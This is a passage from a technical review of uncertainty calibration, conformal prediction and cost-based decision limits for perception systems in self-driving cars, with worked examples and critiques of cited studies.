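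Recalibration can still help under shift. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Cityscapes images with artificial fog, in which isotonic regression lowered a detector's calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0. This error measure includes the position of the bounding box. The detector still located objects less accurately in the fog.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared many uncertainty methods on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, to their knowledge the first rigorous large-scale comparison of this kind. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, cites their work as evidence that many uncertainty measures deteriorate under shift.

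### Selective prediction under shift

In selective prediction, a system acts only on the predictions with the highest scores. Its results depend on the order of the scores, and a map that only rises leaves that order alone. Platt scaling and isotonic regression therefore can't improve the choice of predictions. (Temperature scaling can swap two images when there are more than two classes, but Rabanser finds the effect negligible in practice.)

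He compares real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy on all inputs is $a$ and the acceptance rate is $q$, the accuracy of the accepted predictions is at most

$$\text{ideal accuracy}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q\le a\\ a/q & \text{if } q>a.\end{cases}$$

A model that is right 80% of the time could in principle accept half of its inputs without an error, or nine tenths with an accuracy of 89%. The average distance between this ideal and the real system over all acceptance rates is the selective classification gap. Rabanser measured it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

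| Network | Measure | Plain confidence | After temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| | Gap to ideal | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| | Gap to ideal | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| | Gap to ideal | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

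For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. An ensemble narrows the gap because averaging several networks changes the order of the predictions. Fitting one calibration map for clear frames and another for fog can do the same, because a foggy prediction can then drop below a clear one that had the same raw confidence.

The gap widened as Rabanser made the shift stronger, both on artificially corrupted photographs and on synthetic data. He also found that shift contributed to the gap on tissue images from a different hospital. He concluded that selective prediction needs additional safeguards under shift.

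However, part of that widening comes from the drop in accuracy alone. If the scores are no better than random, the gap equals $-a\ln a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. That is 0.05 for a model with 95% accuracy and 0.25 for one with 70%. The order is equally useless in both cases, but the second gap is five times as large because there are more errors to sort out. To find out whether the order itself got worse, a developer would also have to check how often a correct prediction outranks a wrong one.

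### Objects without a score

An object detector scores only the boxes it draws, so recalibrating those scores does nothing for the objects it misses. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2023 detector trained on one driving dataset and tested on another. At its chosen threshold, 13.2% of its boxes were false, and it missed 58.1% of the objects, which even perfectly calibrated box scores would not have shown.

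Lowering the threshold recovers only some of the missed objects. Taylor and colleagues kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001, and their YOLOv8x detector still missed 11% to 18% of the objects. The developer has to count those misses by comparing the detector's output with labelled images, as the wrapper and CUBICS do.

### Split conformal prediction

Recalibration takes an answer and estimates how likely it is to be right. Conformal prediction, which researchers developed from the late 1990s on, fixes the probability in advance and widens the answer until it meets that probability. The common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model:

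1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is large when the answer $y$ fits the model's output badly. For an estimated distance, it can be the absolute error in metres. For a classifier, it can be one minus the probability of class $y$.
2. Compute the score for $n$ labelled examples that played no part in the training.
3. Choose the share $\alpha$ of cases that may go wrong, and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score as the limit $\hat q$.
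4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

Suppose a car has 19 labelled distance estimates and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The limit is the 18th smallest error, say 3.1 metres. When the model estimates that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, the car uses the range from 16.9 to 23.1 metres.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. If the new case and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ordering, so it falls among the lowest 18 with a probability of 18/20. In general,

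$$1-\alpha\ \le\ \Pr\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $C(x)$ is the returned set and the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. This probability is the coverage.

Coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration examples and a target of 90%, about one calibration set in 18 gives true coverage below 85%. An error bound like the wrapper's is stricter because it holds, with a stated confidence, for the developer's actual calibration set.

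The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model, because a bad model gets wider sets. Taylor and colleagues found an example when they reproduced SeqCRC, a conformal method for detectors. Its published code seems to shift the boxes when it processes images of different sizes together. In their check with eight images at a time, the detector's average precision fell from 45.1 to 10.7, and the factor by which the method enlarges its boxes rose from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54. The published error rate was still on target, at 4.9% against a limit of 5%. A developer therefore has to check the size of the sets as well as their coverage.

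### Conformal prediction for detectors

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) tests split conformal prediction on three driving datasets. Each of the four box coordinates gets its own interval with $\alpha=0.1$. The guaranteed coverage for the whole box is only $1-4\times0.1=60\%$, because in the worst case no two coordinates fail on the same box. The measured coverage was between 69% and 75%.

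They also divided each error by the detector's own estimate of its uncertainty, so that hard boxes got wider margins than easy ones. On KITTI, the overlap between the true box and the enlarged one rose from 75% to 80%, while coverage fell from 75% to 72%. On CODA, a dataset the detector wasn't trained on, the best version raised overlap from 45% to 51%.

Ries and colleagues present CODA as a test under distribution shift, and the detector was trained on other data. But in each run they calibrated on 80% of the CODA predictions and tested on the rest, so the calibration and test cases came from the same source and the guarantee should hold. Keeping that guarantee is harder when a car enters fog with limits calibrated in clear weather.

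None of these figures includes missed objects. Conformal risk control does, because it sets the detector's confidence threshold by counting misses. Let $\hat R(\tau)$ be the average share of objects per image that the detector misses at threshold $\tau$. The developer takes the highest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

With 100 calibration images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss up to 19.2% of the objects in those images. Taylor and colleagues used this rule for the weather thresholds in the first section. No threshold could meet a limit of 10%, because the detector never finds 11% to 18% of the objects.

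### What exchangeability rules out

Calibration data from clear days and test data from the night are not exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer holds. When Taylor and colleagues used clear-day data to set a detector's threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night.

Coverage can also be too high. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) predicts the paths of road users and calibrates the predictions on traffic slower than 5 m/s. Coverage was 89.7% on slow traffic and 99.8% on faster traffic, which tends to go straight and is easier to predict. The paper concludes that a shift in speed never lowers coverage, but it tests only the change from hard cases to easy ones. Calibrating on fast traffic and testing on slow traffic would probably make coverage too low.

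The same paper mistakenly states that its guarantee needs exchangeability but not identical distributions; exchangeable cases always have the same distribution. Its other test of shift, on pedestrian paths from scenes the model had not seen, reaches 90.9% on average. That test used half of each new scene for calibration, so the calibration and test data again came from the same scene.

A second problem is that, even with exchangeable data, coverage is guaranteed only on average. Suppose 90% of frames are clear and 10% are foggy, and that coverage is 93% in the clear frames and 63% in the foggy ones. The average is $0.9\times93\%+0.1\times63\%=90\%$, which is the guaranteed level, but the sets fail in more than a third of the foggy frames. In a week when half of the frames are foggy, the average falls to 78%.

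Published tests often report only such averages. Taylor and colleagues found one earlier conformal method for adverse driving conditions, but its coverage figure pools all conditions and leaves out road users that the detector missed.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every frame

Without further assumptions, no method can provide 90% coverage for each individual frame from finite data and still give useful answers.

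Suppose a particular kind of lens flare occurs in one frame in 10,000. A calibration set of 1,000 independent frames then has a 90.5% chance of containing no example of it, in which case the data give no information about the right answers for frames with the flare. A method that guarantees 90% coverage on those frames, whatever the right answers are, must therefore include each possible answer often enough to reach 90% if that answer is the true one. Even if its range always contains the right answer when the calibration set includes the flare, it must include any given answer with a probability of at least $(0.9-0.095)/0.905$, or 89%, when the set doesn't. Its range for a pedestrian's distance would then contain, on average, at least 89% of the distances under consideration.

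Any exact image occurs in far fewer than one in 10,000 frames, and for a single image the figure approaches 90%. Such a set is valid but gives the car no information. To avoid this, we can assume that similar frames have similar errors, or settle for coverage within groups of frames. The corrections for distribution shift rely on assumptions of this kind, except for one that needs feedback instead.

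### Reweighting the calibration data

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed weighting the calibration examples with the importance weights described earlier for estimating error rates. The limit $\hat q$ is then the smallest value for which the examples with scores up to $\hat q$ carry at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight, including the weight of the new input. If fog rises from 10% to 50% of frames, each foggy calibration frame gets a weight of 5 and each clear one a weight of 0.56. This restores 90% coverage on average over the new mix, though coverage in fog alone may still be lower.

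As before, the weights are right only under covariate shift. The method also assumes that the developer knows the weights and that every kind of input on the road occurs in the calibration data. Unequal weights also reduce precision. In the fog example, 1,000 calibration frames give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. A new frame with a weight above 111 would leave no finite limit, so the method would return every possible answer, which is at least a correct response to an unfamiliar image.

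For camera images, the main difficulty is estimating the weights. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2024 method that avoids the exact ratio by giving less weight to calibration cases that seem less relevant. In a synthetic series with sudden changes, it lowered the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, just below the 20% limit. Its guarantee includes a penalty for the distance between the old and new distributions, which is unknown in practice. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new conditions and includes fog among its tests. Unlabelled images don't determine the error rate, so a method like this also depends on an assumption about the labels.

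### A separate limit for each group

The developer can also compute separate limits for clear and foggy frames. Coverage then holds within each group, however common fog becomes, as long as the car assigns each frame to the right group and the frames within each group are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if the fog on the road is thicker than in the calibration data.

Groups with few calibration objects can't support strict coverage targets. For 99% coverage of a whole box, each of the four coordinates may fail in only 0.25% of cases, so each group needs at least 399 calibration objects to produce a finite limit. The 22 people in the CUBICS record for fog at dawn or dusk could support at most 83% coverage, even if they were independent.

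Ries and colleagues tried separate limits for each class of object. Coverage hardly changed when the true class was given. A car has to predict the class, so on KITTI they built a set of plausible classes and used the widest limit among them. Average overlap with the true box dropped from 75% to 68% with fixed margins and from 80% to 77% with scaled ones. They left out the other two datasets, where the classifier was less certain and the sets of classes would have been larger. An uncertain weather label would widen the limits in the same way.

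*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tests what happens when the mix of groups changes. Across test environments with different mixes of 26 domains, the standard method fell short of its target coverage in some, while three adaptive methods reached it in all. Always using the worst group's limit also reached the target, but coverage was far higher than necessary, as if a car kept the safety margins it needs in fog while driving in sunshine.

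### Scores that learn the context

A third repair changes the nonconformity score. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, train a small network to predict how wide the margins around a box should be. Its 13 inputs include the box's position, area and shape and the detector's confidence. Calibration then multiplies all the margins by one factor, which comes from the ratios of actual errors to predicted margins. These are the results for one of their detectors, with a target of 90%:

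| Dataset | Coverage, fixed margins | Coverage, learned margins | Average width, fixed | Average width, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.6 pixels | 41.9 pixels |
| BDD100K | 91.9% | 89.6% | 59.8 pixels | 28.8 pixels |
| Cityscapes | 91.2% | 88.7% | 100.0 pixels | 53.8 pixels |

The learned margins are about half as wide, and a two- or three-point difference in coverage is unlikely to explain all of that. They are also wider in harder cases. On BDD100K, margins were 14% wider for boxes with the wrong class than for boxes with the right one.

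The training deliberately aims for higher coverage on small objects (90%) than on large ones (85%), and the measured figures were 94.2% and 84.7%. Large objects in a camera image are often the nearest, so a pedestrian just in front of the car may get the least protection. The average coverage of about 90% obscures both this difference and the effect of fog.

In classification, Kumar and colleagues report prediction sets 4.7% to 9.9% smaller than those of standard scores. Coverage was between 88.0% and 89.9% on the five datasets, below the 90% target on all of them, so the sets may be smaller partly because they miss more correct answers. Kumar and colleagues also replace the exact limit with a weighted average of five neighbouring scores. They describe this as conservative, but three of the five scores lie below the required score and only one lies above it, so the average tends to make the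 sets slightly smaller. The effect is tiny with a large calibration set, but the usual proof of coverage no longer applies.

The same idea worked for a simulated robot that uses faulty sensors to plan a path around obstacles. A network sets the robot's safety margin from 20 features, such as the width of the passage. The robot succeeded in 91.5% of trials, compared with 87.8% when it used a fixed conformal margin. Its paths were 4.5% longer than those of a planner without margins, while the fixed margin made them 12.2% longer.

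The detection tests use the box's geometry and the detector's confidence as context, but not weather or light. Every test also draws its calibration and test images from the same dataset. A learned score can distribute the margins more sensibly than a fixed one, but both require exchangeable calibration and test data. If fog changes how box features relate to errors, the calibrated factor will be wrong.

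### Online adjustment and the missing labels

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 to drop exchangeability and correct the limit while the system runs. After each prediction, the method checks whether the set contained the truth, writes $\text{err}_t=1$ if it did not and 0 if it did, and updates the level for the next prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

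With a target of $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma=0.01$, each failure lowers the level by 0.009 and so widens the next set. Each success raises it by 0.001. Over $T$ predictions, the failure rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T},$$

whatever the data do. For a starting level of 0.1, this is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 frames and 0.9 after 10,000, or about 17 minutes at ten frames a second. The promise concerns the long run only. The failures may all fall in the first seconds after the car enters fog, as long as later successes balance them.

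The method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction, and a car rarely gets it. It may still suit some tasks, such as forecasting where a cyclist will be in three seconds, because the car can check the forecast three seconds later if the tracker has not lost the cyclist. The car can also check its reading of a distant sign when it gets closer. But if it drives past a pedestrian without ever detecting them, it gets no signal that it made a mistake.

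Counting such cases as successes is worse than leaving the limit alone. If the car detects only half of its failures, the update loosens the limit until detected failures reach 10%, when the true failure rate is 20%. A laser scanner could supply some of the missing answers, but it may miss the same pedestrian in the fog.

Human labellers can find these misses in recorded images days or weeks after the drive. Their labels come too late for the online update, but the developer can add the labelled foggy frames to the calibration data and recompute the limit for fog.

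## Letting the stakes decide what a score permits

Whether a car should act on a prediction depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would cause, and what drawbacks caution would have. An error probability of 0.01 is therefore not enough to decide, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

### An error limit from two costs

Suppose the car can either act on a prediction or use a fallback, such as slowing down. Write $e$ for the error probability, $L$ for the cost of an error and $c$ for the cost of the fallback. If the car acts, its average cost is $eL$. If it uses the fallback, it pays $c$ whether or not the prediction was right. Acting is therefore cheaper when

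$$eL<c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad e<\frac{c}{L}.$$

C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can refuse to classify an input. In the example below, the fallback costs 2 and the error probability is 0.01 in both places:

| Place | Cost of an error | Limit on $e$ | Average cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 100 | 0.02 | 1 | Act |
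| School zone | 1,000 | 0.002 | 10 | Fallback |

The costs can be in any unit, because the limit depends only on their ratio, but the scale of $e$ matters. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) compared two measures of model uncertainty on a small racing car and a four-legged robot. The values were around 0.01 for a deep ensemble and around 1 for a method called SCOD. A limit of 0.02 might accept most inputs with the ensemble and almost none with SCOD, so a developer has to convert such values into error probabilities before applying the rule.

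A developer also has to choose between using the best estimate of $e$ and using its upper bound. In the earlier example of 2 errors in 200 frames, the estimate was 0.01 and the 99.9% bound was 0.055. On the ordinary road, the system would act if it used the estimate but not if it used the bound. The average loss is proportional to $e$, so using a good estimate minimizes loss in the long run. Using the bound has the same effect as treating an error as 5.5 times as serious, which seems a sensible precaution when there is little data.

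Higher stakes also require more testing. To show with 99.9% confidence that $e$ is below 0.02, a developer needs 342 independent frames without an error. For a limit of 0.002, the number is 3,451.

### Lowering the limit near a school

Farhad and colleagues didn't test their school-zone proposal, which could mean either a stricter acceptance threshold or a more sensitive uncertainty estimate. Changing the threshold fits their definition of uncertainty as expected inaccuracy. Gerber and colleagues similarly define a wrapper's uncertainty as the likelihood that the model's outcome is incorrect. Neither definition includes the harm an error would do.

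For a single decision, both readings can give the same result. If the developer multiplies every error probability $e$ by ten near schools and keeps the limit at 0.02, a frame passes when $10e<0.02$, or $e<0.002$. The readings differ when someone checks the score or uses it for another purpose.

Among 10,000 frames near schools with a true error probability of 0.01, about 100 contain an error. The inflated score predicts 1,000, which adds 0.0081 to the unreliability part of the Brier score. If the detector deteriorates and makes 300 errors, the count is still far below 1,000, so the check gives no warning. Multiplying by ten also turns an error probability of 0.15 into 1.5, which exceeds the maximum possible probability of 1.

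Inflating the score can also count the same danger twice. Suppose the planning software already accounts for the school by using an error cost of 1,000. With a true error probability of 0.001, acting costs 1 on average and the fallback costs 2, so the car should act. If the planner receives 0.01 instead, it calculates an average cost of 10 and slows down. The car now acts only when the true error probability is below 0.0002, a tenth of the limit the developer intended.

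Some of the danger near a school belongs in the score because pedestrians are in range more often there. Suppose the failure is "a pedestrian in range is missing from the output" and the detector misses 35% of people. If someone is in range in 1 of 1,000 decisions on a motorway and 1 of 20 near a school, the error probabilities are 0.00035 and 0.0175. A developer can check this increase by counting how often the failure occurs. $L$ must then describe the harm from one missed pedestrian. If the developer also raises $L$ because there are more pedestrians near schools, those pedestrians are counted twice.

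SCUE would need changes before it could support a limit of 0.002. If its calibration batches hold 50 images, like the windows in the traffic-sign test, their error rates can differ only in steps of 0.02. SCUE also gives an estimate of exactly 0 for windows very close to the training data, so the rule would permit acting on them whatever the stakes. The developer could replace the zero with an upper bound calculated from counted errors.

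Changing the limit can also change the acceptance rate abruptly. In Farhad and colleagues' tests with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the number of rejected windows from 11 to 139, because many estimates lay just below 0.5. A developer should check for such a jump before using a stricter limit near schools.

### Keeping speed, slowing down or stopping

The same calculation works with more than two responses. Each has a fixed cost, which the car always pays, and an error cost, which it pays only if the prediction is wrong. Suppose that an error costs 1,000 at full speed, 200 after slowing down and 10 if the car stops, and that the fixed costs are 0, 1 and 8. The average costs are:

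| Response | Average cost | At $e=0.0005$ | At $e=0.01$ | At $e=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | $1{,}000e$ | **0.5** | 10 | 100 |
| Slow down | $1+200e$ | 1.1 | **3** | 21 |
| Stop | $8+10e$ | 8.0 | 8.1 | **9** |

The limits are the values of $e$ at which neighbouring actions have equal losses. The car should keep its speed when $e$ is below $1/800$ (0.00125), slow down when $e$ is between $1/800$ and $7/190$ (about 0.037), and stop when $e$ is higher.

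Slowing down is valuable here because it removes most of the danger for a small fixed loss. Without that option, the car would maintain its speed until the error probability reached 0.0081. At a probability of 0.005, maintaining speed would have an average loss of 5, compared with 2 for slowing down. If the fixed loss from slowing down were above about 6.5, one of the other responses would always have a lower average loss.

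When the error probability $e$ hovers around 0.00125, the car would keep switching between two speeds. A small penalty for each change prevents this. With a penalty of 0.4, the car slows down when $e$ rises above 0.00175 and speeds up again only when it falls below 0.00075. The penalty doesn't alter the score, so the score remains calibrated.

The error probability and the costs also have to refer to the same period. If the detector misses one pedestrian for two seconds at ten frames a second, counting each frame separately would turn one possible collision into 20. A car that updates its speed once a second should use the probability of a dangerous miss during that second, calculated to account for the dependence between frames.

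### Estimating the danger of a perception error

An error cost of 1,000 is an average over very different cases, from a missed pedestrian behind a barrier to one in the lane ahead. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate how much a particular failure matters for the car's planned path:

1. A separate monitor identifies the failure. For example, the radar may have detected an obstacle that the camera missed and the system then discarded.
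2. A generator produces plausible versions of the scene that include the obstacle.
3. A prediction model samples possible futures for the perceived scene and for the plausible ones. Each future gets a cost, based for example on the time to a collision.
4. The method compares the two sets of costs.

Let $A$ be the cost of a future in the perceived scene and $B$ the cost in a plausible scene. The method picks a cost $\theta$ that a share $p$ of the perceived futures do not exceed, and calculates the relative scenario risk:

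$$R(p)=\Pr(B>\theta \mid A\le\theta).$$

$R(p)$ is the probability that the plausible scene is dangerous when the perceived one looks acceptable. The car raises an alarm if a lower confidence limit for $R(p)$ exceeds 0.9. If a vehicle cuts in ahead, both scenes are dangerous, so misjudging the speed of a distant cyclist wouldn't by itself trigger an alarm.

Antonante and colleagues designed 100 scenarios from the driving dataset nuPlan and added failures such as missing obstacles, false obstacles and wrong speeds. Of these scenarios, 24 ended in a collision. F1 combines precision and recall, and the counts for the two comparison methods follow from their published rates:

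| Method | Collisions with an alarm (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative scenario risk | 22 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Probability of collision | 22 | 57 | 0.43 |
| Worst-case behaviour of other road users | 23 | 71 | 0.39 |
| An alarm every time | 24 | 76 | 0.39 |

The alarms came a mean of 4.72 seconds and a median of 3.03 seconds before the collision. The comparison methods were weak, since one did no better than a permanent alarm. The score of 0.86 is also the best of six settings tested on the same scenarios, and the others scored between 0.70 and 0.79. The alarms missed 2 of only 24 collisions, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 1% to 27%.

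The test also simplified the hardest part, which is generating plausible scenes from sensor data. Antonante and colleagues took the true scene and added small random errors, such as 0.2 metres in position. In a real car, at least one sensor or module would have to perceive an obstacle correctly for the plausible scenes to include it. If fog hides a pedestrian from every sensor and module, the scenes won't include that person.

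The confidence limit doesn't cover the best setting either. With 1,000 sampled futures per scene and 90% confidence, the formula adds a margin of 0.039 to $p$. The best setting uses $p=0.99$, so the formula requires a cost that 102.9% of the perceived futures do not exceed, which is impossible. The lower limit then becomes 0, and the printed algorithm could never raise an alarm. The software presumably handles this case differently, but then the stated guarantee doesn't apply. A valid limit at this setting would require about 15,000 samples.

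At $p=0.95$, the formula works but is very demanding, because about 94% of the plausible futures must be costlier than nearly all of the perceived ones before the car raises an alarm. If a missed pedestrian made half of the futures dangerous and left the rest unchanged, the car would raise no alarm, although a 50% chance of hitting someone is far above any of the cost-based limits here. Antonante and colleagues suggest different thresholds for different levels of danger or places, such as motorways and drop-off areas. The cost rule could set those thresholds, using the reliability score for the probability of a failure and the sampled futures to estimate how likely that failure is to cause harm.

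### From single failures to a collision rate

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, estimated how often the whole car would collide. Their method uses a bow-tie diagram, which shows how a threat can lead to an accident and which barriers can prevent it. In their driving example, the threats are pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path. The neural network that steers the car is one barrier, and an emergency brake that relies on radar is another. The collision rate is the sum over all threats of

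$$\text{threat rate}\times\Pr(\text{network fails})\times\Pr(\text{brake fails}).$$

Suppose the car meets two threats a minute, the network fails in 10% of them, and the brake fails in 20% of those cases. The rate $\lambda$ is then 0.04 collisions a minute, and the probability of at least one collision in a minute is $1-e^{-\lambda}$, or 3.9%. If heavy rain raises the failure probabilities to 30% and 50%, the rate becomes 0.3 and the probability 26%.

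The network's failure probability depends on blur and occlusion detectors for three cameras and on a shift signal based on reconstruction error. Hartsell and colleagues used 300 simulated scenarios to relate these signals to failures to slow down for another vehicle, and fitted an S-shaped curve for the shift signal. SCUE converts a shift signal to an error probability in the same way, but there the error is a wrong label rather than a failure of the driving system.

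They then ran 608 tests in the CARLA simulator, which averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. A model with this fixed rate gave the observed counts a log-likelihood of −740.7, while the changing estimates gave −709.8 (higher is better). The comparison favours the fixed rate, since nobody would know the true average in advance. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but the ratio is $e^{30.9}$, or about 26 trillion. That is the product over all the runs, and for a typical run the changing estimate made the outcome only about 5% more probable.

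The estimates were too high when they exceeded one collision a minute. A car fit for public roads would have a far lower collision rate than any in the test, so the test provides no evidence about calibration at realistic rates. Multiplying the failure probabilities also assumes that the barriers fail independently given the measured conditions. In the example without rain, both fail in 2% of threats if they are independent, but in 10% if the brake fails whenever the network does. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it depends on raised the processing time from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds.

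Hartsell and colleagues define risk as likelihood times severity, but leave estimating severity during driving to future work. Their method therefore outputs a collision rate, and a developer still has to supply the severity of a collision. A preliminary simulation of an underwater vehicle shows how such a rate could guide a response. The estimated likelihood of collision rose to 0.25 when a thruster lost power and fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters.

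In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) searched for dangerous test scenes by adding the collision rate to penalty points for running stop signs or red lights and for leaving the route. They counted a scene as high-risk if the sum exceeded 0.65. With two guided search methods, 92% and 83% of the scenes were high-risk, compared with 56% to 71% for three simpler methods. This mainly shows that the search worked, because the guided methods used the same sum to choose their next scenes.

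Traffic violations were rare even in scenes with a high estimated risk of collision. Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute this to the well-trained network and the effective emergency brake. The estimate should already account for both, so their explanation suggests that it was too high, although traffic violations and collisions are different events. After they retrained the network with 50 of the high-risk scenes, the number of test scenes with violations or collisions fell from 11 to 6 out of 80, a difference that could be due to chance.

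### Giving the worst cases more weight

Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, consider a car that has to decide how to treat a traffic sign. Their method uses conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the cost over only the worst share $\varepsilon$ of cases. In the following invented example, the sign is a speed limit with probability 0.95 and a stop sign with probability 0.05:

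| Car treats the sign as | Cost if it is a speed limit | Cost if it is a stop sign | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 0 | 20 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Stop sign | 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 2 |

Treating the sign as a speed limit has the better ordinary average, but stopping has the better tail average. With $\varepsilon=1$, the tail average covers every case, so the method gives the same answer as the cost rule. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the method more cautious. If the developer, out of caution, has already raised the cost of running a stop sign, using the tail average applies that caution a second time.

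The probabilities in this method need the same scrutiny as any other score. Liu and colleagues collect the network's outputs over a short stretch of the approach, fit a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution for sets of probabilities) to them, and calculate how often each label would have the highest probability. This measures how much the network's output varies with noise rather than how often it is correct. If the network classifies a dirty stop sign as a speed limit every time, the method assigns almost no probability to a stop sign, and the calculated risk is close to zero. They test ten signs from the German benchmark with artificial noise and reduced resolution, which doesn't cover defects such as dirt. A calibrated error probability for each possible confusion would fit into the same formula.

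### Who sets the costs

Liu and colleagues leave the cost table to the user. Their own table is in thousands of euros and is based on estimated costs of traffic-sign violations, such as fines and vehicle damage. A table built only from these costs would greatly undervalue a collision with a pedestrian, so the user would have to add the costs of injuries and deaths.

Hartsell and colleagues instead provide for a maximum acceptable rate for each severity class. This avoids explicitly putting a price on an injury, and a regulator may find it easier to state. But every limit still implies a price. For example, a developer who accepts error probabilities up to 0.002 when slowing down costs 2 is treating an error as if it cost 1,000.

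A delay mostly affects the passengers, while an error mostly harms the pedestrian the system missed. A manufacturer that wants a smooth ride therefore has a reason to set the limit too high, and someone outside the company should be able to review it. The losses assigned to delays and errors don't have to be exact. If the true loss from an error is between 500 and 2,000, the limit is between 0.001 and 0.004, and the uncertainty matters only for frames whose error probability falls in that range.

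A car can be too cautious. Antonante and colleagues point out that perception failures are so frequent that triggering a fallback for each one would badly impair the car's performance. Needless braking can also be dangerous. Liu and colleagues treat mistaking a 30 mph limit for a stop sign as more dangerous than mistaking it for a 15 mph limit. The fixed cost of stopping should therefore include the risk that another vehicle hits the car from behind. If fast, dense traffic raises that fixed cost from 8 to 40 in the graded example, the car should stop only when the error probability exceeds 0.205, so at 0.1 slowing down would now be better than stopping.

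The fallback may also depend on the failing component. A car that pulls over in fog still needs its perception system to find a free shoulder, so the error cost of stopping could be much higher than the 10 in the example, particularly if the car has to cross another lane first.

Even a well-chosen limit will produce many slowdowns that look unnecessary afterwards. At an error probability of 0.01 near a school, 99 of 100 slowdowns happen when there is no error. Those 99 add up to a loss of 198, while the one error they guard against would be a loss of 1,000. Passengers see only the slowdowns, so their complaints are poor evidence that the limit is too strict.

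A developer can make some of these decisions before the trip. Herd and colleagues suggest using the record for each situation to restrict the ODD, choose where to test more and calculate how much the detector contributes to the whole system's risk. If the rule would make the car stop whenever it met fog at dawn, it would be better to exclude that situation from the ODD than to have the car stop on a motorway.

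### Scores that weight camera frames

Some systems use reliability scores inside the perception system, to decide how much each frame contributes to the car's picture of its surroundings. Dey, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *RCT-AD*, do this in a network that combines several cameras into a bird's-eye view and plans the car's path. For each frame, they add five indicators between 0 and 1:

| Indicator | Weight | Invented example |
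|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the previous bird's-eye view | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Average detection confidence | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Certainty of the segmentation (one minus its entropy) | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Stability of tracked objects | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Image quality, from exposure and blur | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.875** |

If the sum is at least 0.85, the system stores the frame's features in a memory of up to six frames. Otherwise, it mixes them with the most reliable stored features, after correcting for the car's movement. The current frame's share of the mixture is its score divided by the two scores added together, so a frame with 0.6 gets a share of 0.4 next to a stored frame with 0.9. The system then recalculates the score and repeats the step if it is still too low. After a set number of failed attempts, the system uses the stored features alone.

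This improved perception on the driving dataset nuScenes. The reliability module raised the larger network's combined detection score from 58.8 to 61.5. The threshold strongly affected the smaller version, which scored 48.6 at a threshold of 0.65, 51.1 at 0.75 and 55.6 at 0.85. Since 0.85 was the highest value tested, a stricter threshold might work better. Changing either of the two largest weights by 0.10 lowered the score by only 0.6 to 1.3 points.

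The weighted sum lies between 0 and 1, but that doesn't make it a probability. Nothing in its construction relates a score of 0.875 to a frequency of errors, and Dey and colleagues don't test its calibration. Adding indicators also has a weakness. In the table's example, image quality has a weight of 0.10, so the sum can reach 0.90 even when image quality is 0, and a bad image alone can never push a frame below the threshold.

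The other four indicators depend on the network's own output. If the network misses the same pedestrian in every frame, its bird's-eye views still agree, its tracks remain stable and its confidence in the other objects is unaffected. Mixing in old features can also raise the score without adding current information, because the mixture agrees better with the previous view. This could be harmful when a pedestrian steps into the road just as glare lowers the score, since the stored features show an empty road.

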